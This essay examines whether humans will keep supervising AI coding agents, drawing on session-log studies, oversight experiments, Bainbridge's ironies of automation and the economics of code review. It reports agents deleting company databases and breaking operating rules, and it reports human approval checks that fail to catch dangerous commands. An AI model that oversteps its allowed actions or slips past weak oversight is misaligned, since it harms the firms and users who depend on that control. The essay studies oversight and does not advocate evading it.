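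The largest public record of people working with agents is SWE-chat, a collection of session logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from more than 700 public projects. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code the developer committed. In 25 per cent, it wrote none of that code and instead explained code, found faults or handled routine chores. Sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code grew from under 20 per cent of the total in February to more than half in recent months.

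After about half of their prompts, the developers interrupted the agent or pushed back by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, so it was mostly up to the developers to notice misunderstandings. This supervision fits the prediction well. However, a language model labelled the pushback, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking its labels at face value.

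Narayanan and Kapoor cite the April version of the logs, in which only 44 per cent of agent-written code survived into commits, and code written almost entirely by agents had nine times the rate of security flaws found in code written by people. In the September version, which has three times as many sessions, 59 per cent of agent-written code survived, and the rate of security flaws was just under four times that of code written by people. Agents may have improved, or the newer projects may differ from the older ones, which were fewer and relied more on Claude Code. Either way, these two figures now give much weaker support to the claim that agents need close supervision.

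The developers in SWE-chat also chose to take part, by installing a new logging tool and publishing their sessions. About 16 per cent of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool. If a developer abandoned an agent's work completely, the session usually left no record, which makes agents look better than they were. The logs also don't show how long developers spent reading the code. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on testimony for that, including the developer Simon Willison's account of being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from supervising agents.

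### Fewer new jobs, and which ones

Employment figures give a rougher picture. Narayanan and Kapoor report an estimate by US Federal Reserve economists that since the release of ChatGPT, employment in jobs that rely on coding has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. According to The Decoder, the economists calculated how many programmers there would be if every industry had kept the same proportion of them and only the industries' sizes had changed. The three points are the shortfall against that benchmark, and employment still grew. The method removes the effect of a slump in the technology industry, but not other reasons a firm might have for employing fewer coders. It also doesn't count people who left to work for themselves.

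Job growth can slow while supervision takes up a growing share of the work in the remaining jobs. A longer-running trend is better evidence of how the work itself is changing. For over two decades, US statisticians have counted programmers, who mostly write code to other people's specifications, separately from software engineers, who also help decide what to build and answer for the result. Programming jobs have declined over that time, and they pay much less than software engineering jobs. Jobs limited to carrying out specifications were therefore declining long before coding agents existed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to speed this up.

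### How long will people keep the outer layers?

AI companies use their own agents more heavily than almost anyone, so their figures may indicate where the rest of the industry is going. According to an October 2026 Infobae report, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. This figure covers only the executing layer, because it measures who wrote the code. It could be just as high at a company whose engineers specify every change and read every line.

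Another of Anthropic's figures is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading work is different from writing the code, and if it includes choosing how to approach a problem, AI has begun to take over some of the deciding. Claude did this under human supervision, so people still had the kind of job Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but with more checking and less specifying. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a different definition of "led" could change it a lot.

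Google DeepMind's figure looks more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that about 88 per cent of the laboratory's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This does not conflict with Anthropic's 90 per cent, because a person can steer a change without writing any of it. But the figure counts changes rather than hours, so a change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that needed a day's work.

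Some engineers are already giving up part of the checking. In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Paxton (2026) argues that reading every line of code is increasingly a waste of a person's time. Paxton proposes that agents review the code in detail and that a person read their report to judge whether the change was worth making. Paxton also expects AI to draft more of the design documents that specify a program, while people decide which problems are worth solving and what counts as a good result. People would still specify and supervise, but at a higher level, so each person could cover far more software.

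The amount of work left for engineers depends on the total number of changes. If the share of changes that need a person fell from 88 to 44 per cent, the total would have to double for engineers to handle as many as before. If each of those changes also took half as long to steer, the total would have to quadruple to keep engineers equally busy.

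## Whether people can and will keep supervising AI

Even if AI still needs supervision, people may supervise it badly, or firms may decide not to pay for it. The worry that people will supervise badly is much older than coding agents.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In the early 1980s, engineers often saw human operators as the unreliable part of an industrial plant and tried to automate their job away. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that operators were still left with whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. Mostly this meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary running because something has already gone wrong. But takeovers are rare, and skill fades without use. After years of watching, a once-expert operator may handle the plant like a beginner, and then struggle to tell whether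 the plant or their own last action caused the problem. Bainbridge added that operators at the time relied on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have "an impossible task" if they must judge the decisions of a computer that a firm installed because it makes better decisions than people.

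Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or train on simulators. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, and expected people to remain, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's crane operator avoids most of these problems, because someone who works the controls all day stays in practice. Bainbridge was worried about people in control rooms. An engineer who goes back and forth with a coding agent is more like the crane operator, while one who gives it a task and returns an hour later is more like the person in the control room. The second engineer can at least take time to study the finished code. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing output does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people also need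 to supervise agents while they run. Supervising them this way would bring back the vigilance problem.

### How often people catch the mistakes

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

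Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the results fit Bainbridge's view that supervisors become competent by doing the work. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the mistakes in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Supervisors at work often get such feedback much later or not at all.

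Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test with a worse result. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with that check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so developers with more to lose may be more careful.

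This was human-in-the-loop review, which Narayanan and Kapoor already expected to fail. Anthropic's figures on ordinary use give their view more support. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate is not proof that users are careless, but people seem to exercise more judgement over what the agent should do than over each step.

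Better displays may help supervisors less than designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. The white-box agents that Unger and Narayanan want would reveal similar information.

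In medicine, how much humans add depends on the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 participants. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the scan-reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In a trial that used written cases, doctors scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors with access must have ignored or overruled many good answers.

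Most of these are artificial tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research for relying largely on theory and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Records from a working company are therefore especially useful.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests.

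| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. The automated reviewers may have done the job well, in which case the company needed less human supervision per change than before, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Or the supervision may have been poor and the damage had not yet come to light. As He and colleagues warn, revert rates miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

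The table also gives a rough measure of careful review. Before the target, about eight changes per developer drew a human comment each month, and in April 2026 about nine did. Changes without a human comment rose from about 13 to 35. Colleagues therefore carefully reviewed slightly more changes per developer, but the amount of code grew much faster. The count leaves out the time developers spent checking an agent's work before submitting it, and most of the new supervision may happen then.

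The drop in review is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of it. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it.

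### Losing skills, or never gaining them

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises an observational study of several centres by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, which found that the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI came into routine use. Sánchez treats the fall as a reason for further research, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. One possible cause is workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period.

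Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points. Most of the doctors did roughly 100 to 300 examinations with AI, so the trial cannot show how ten years of use would affect their skills.

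Endoscopists who use AI still steer the camera and study the screen, but an engineer with a coding agent may stop writing code. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a student who said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

That student had skills to lose, but future engineers may never develop them. Today's senior engineers learned to judge code by writing and repairing it for years, and agents are now taking over that work. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI affects employment through slower hiring rather than layoffs, partly because firms that dismiss experienced staff lose the knowledge they need to use AI well. Slower hiring protects current supervisors but leaves fewer people gaining the experience to replace them. A firm saves money immediately by hiring fewer beginners, while the shortage of experienced reviewers comes years later, and each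 firm can hope that its rivals will train new ones.

How far this has happened is uncertain. The hiring slowdown that Narayanan and Kapoor cite covers software engineers of all levels, so it does not show that beginners bear most of it. Junior staff were evidently still useful at the company that He and colleagues studied, where adopting AI raised output by 27 per cent among engineers in the lowest grade and 42 per cent among senior engineers. The difference was not statistically significant.

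In the Seoul keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan recommended mastering a task before using AI for it and said he spends about ten hours a week learning and experimenting. Few employers would give a junior engineer a quarter of the week to do this, especially if the engineer might take the skills to a competitor.

### Will firms pay for it?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to pay for supervision mainly because AI remains unreliable. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

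Ordinary accuracy scores leave out much of what the team wanted to measure, including how consistently an agent performs each task. Suppose one agent always succeeds at seven tasks out of ten and always fails at the other three, while another has a 70 per cent chance of success at every task. Both average 70 per cent accuracy, but a firm can safely give the first agent its seven tasks and can't rely on the second for any of them. If *p* is an agent's chance of completing a task, the team scores its consistency on that task as (2*p* − 1)². Averaged over the ten tasks, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16.

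Narayanan told the Seoul audience that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points in about two years, while accuracy "shot up dramatically". Reliability improved moderately in customer service tasks and barely in the general tasks. Agents became better at estimating their overall success rate but little better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong, which is what a supervisor most needs to know when deciding what to check.

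Rabanser and colleagues leave safety, which they define as how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results, out of the combined score. They report it separately because an average could hide rare disasters. The newest models broke the rules much less often. A firm deciding whether to drop supervision would care about safety more than almost anything else, so the figure of five to ten points probably understates how far the case for supervision has weakened.

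Supervising unreliable AI is worth paying for only if the supervisor catches enough of its mistakes. Suppose it costs $50 to check a change, one change in 100 contains a serious mistake, and the reviewer catches 40 per cent of those mistakes, about the rate in the Python experiment. The firm then spends $12,500 for each mistake it catches. If AI makes half as many mistakes, the cost doubles to $25,000. If customers also bear half the damage, a mistake has to do $50,000 of harm before checking is worth the firm's money. On these numbers, a bank would still check changes to its payment system, but few firms would check changes to an internal dashboard.

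Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the objection that keeping people in control costs too much. They reply that reports of poorly supervised agents deleting company databases are "man bites dog" stories, which spread because such carelessness is unusual and from which other developers learn to be careful. But the stories are only evidence that disasters are rare. Carelessness could still be common, because leaving an agent unsupervised usually causes no disaster, and those cases don't make the news.

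Usage data suggest that people commonly let AI agents act without asking for approval. According to Anthropic, in mid-2026, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. These users may still have been supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. The figures also do not distinguish hobby projects from high-stakes work, such as on a hospital's records system. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of data on poorly supervised, high-stakes use of AI "one of the most critical data gaps we have today".

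Competition seems to reward less checking in ordinary software work. The company that doubled its output measured success by the number of merged changes and kept pace by letting work bypass human reviewers. Anthropic tells business customers that those who replace manual approval with its automated check complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But Narayanan can point to firms that rushed to automate and then ran into costs and legal liability. He argues that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, fully automated or used where the stakes are high, but not all three at once. The market is therefore most likely to preserve supervision where a mistake would be expensive for the firm itself.

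### A tiring job

People may not like supervising AI. Bainbridge described monitoring without the chance to practise as "very boring but very responsible", and knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual control. Workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring lost status, and some insisted on high pay as the last sign of their former standing.

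Reviewing an agent's code is less likely to be boring, but there is a lot of it to review. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. The burden was also uneven, because developers got official credit for submitting changes but not for checking their colleagues' changes. He and colleagues cite research in which AI-assisted programming left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced developers.

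Narayanan expects judgement to gain prestige as technical skill loses it, but concedes that the AI research community currently gives lower status to work that relies on judgement, and that many people will be sad about the change. Whether the work turns out more as Narayanan expects or as Bainbridge describes probably depends on how firms divide it. Someone who decides what to build and then checks the result has an interesting job, while a person who only checks what other people's agents produce is much closer to Bainbridge's operator.

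### From forecast to recommendation

The 2025 essay relied mainly on market forces, reinforced by regulation, but the later versions rely more on politics. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to liability law and industry-specific rules, which already slow AI down and which society could strengthen. A month later Narayanan told the Seoul audience, "We're going to need policy and we're going to need politics". He described a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people as dystopian, however well the AI behaves. His call for "hard work" to prevent that future implies that the market won't reliably punish firms for giving up control.

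In October 2026, Unger and Narayanan partly blamed economic incentives for the amount of research that goes into automation. Yet they call their own plan for changing this "bottom-up, market-driven", and say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. The two claims are consistent if firms have misjudged which approach is more profitable, since those firms would then learn from experience and buy tools that keep people involved. If full automation is more profitable, better tools for collaboration might change that, but otherwise only law or public pressure could keep people in the job.

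Narayanan and Kapoor recommend keeping people accountable even if AI becomes reliable, and events cannot prove a recommendation wrong. If firms stopped supervising AI and governments let them, the two could reasonably say that society had chosen badly.

The doubts about human performance also apply to the recommendation. A law can require a named person to answer for an AI system's work, but if that person misses most of the mistakes, the public mainly gains someone to blame. To reduce errors too, lawmakers would have to require the time and hands-on practice that Bainbridge asked for, which would make supervision more expensive and give firms a stronger reason to avoid it.
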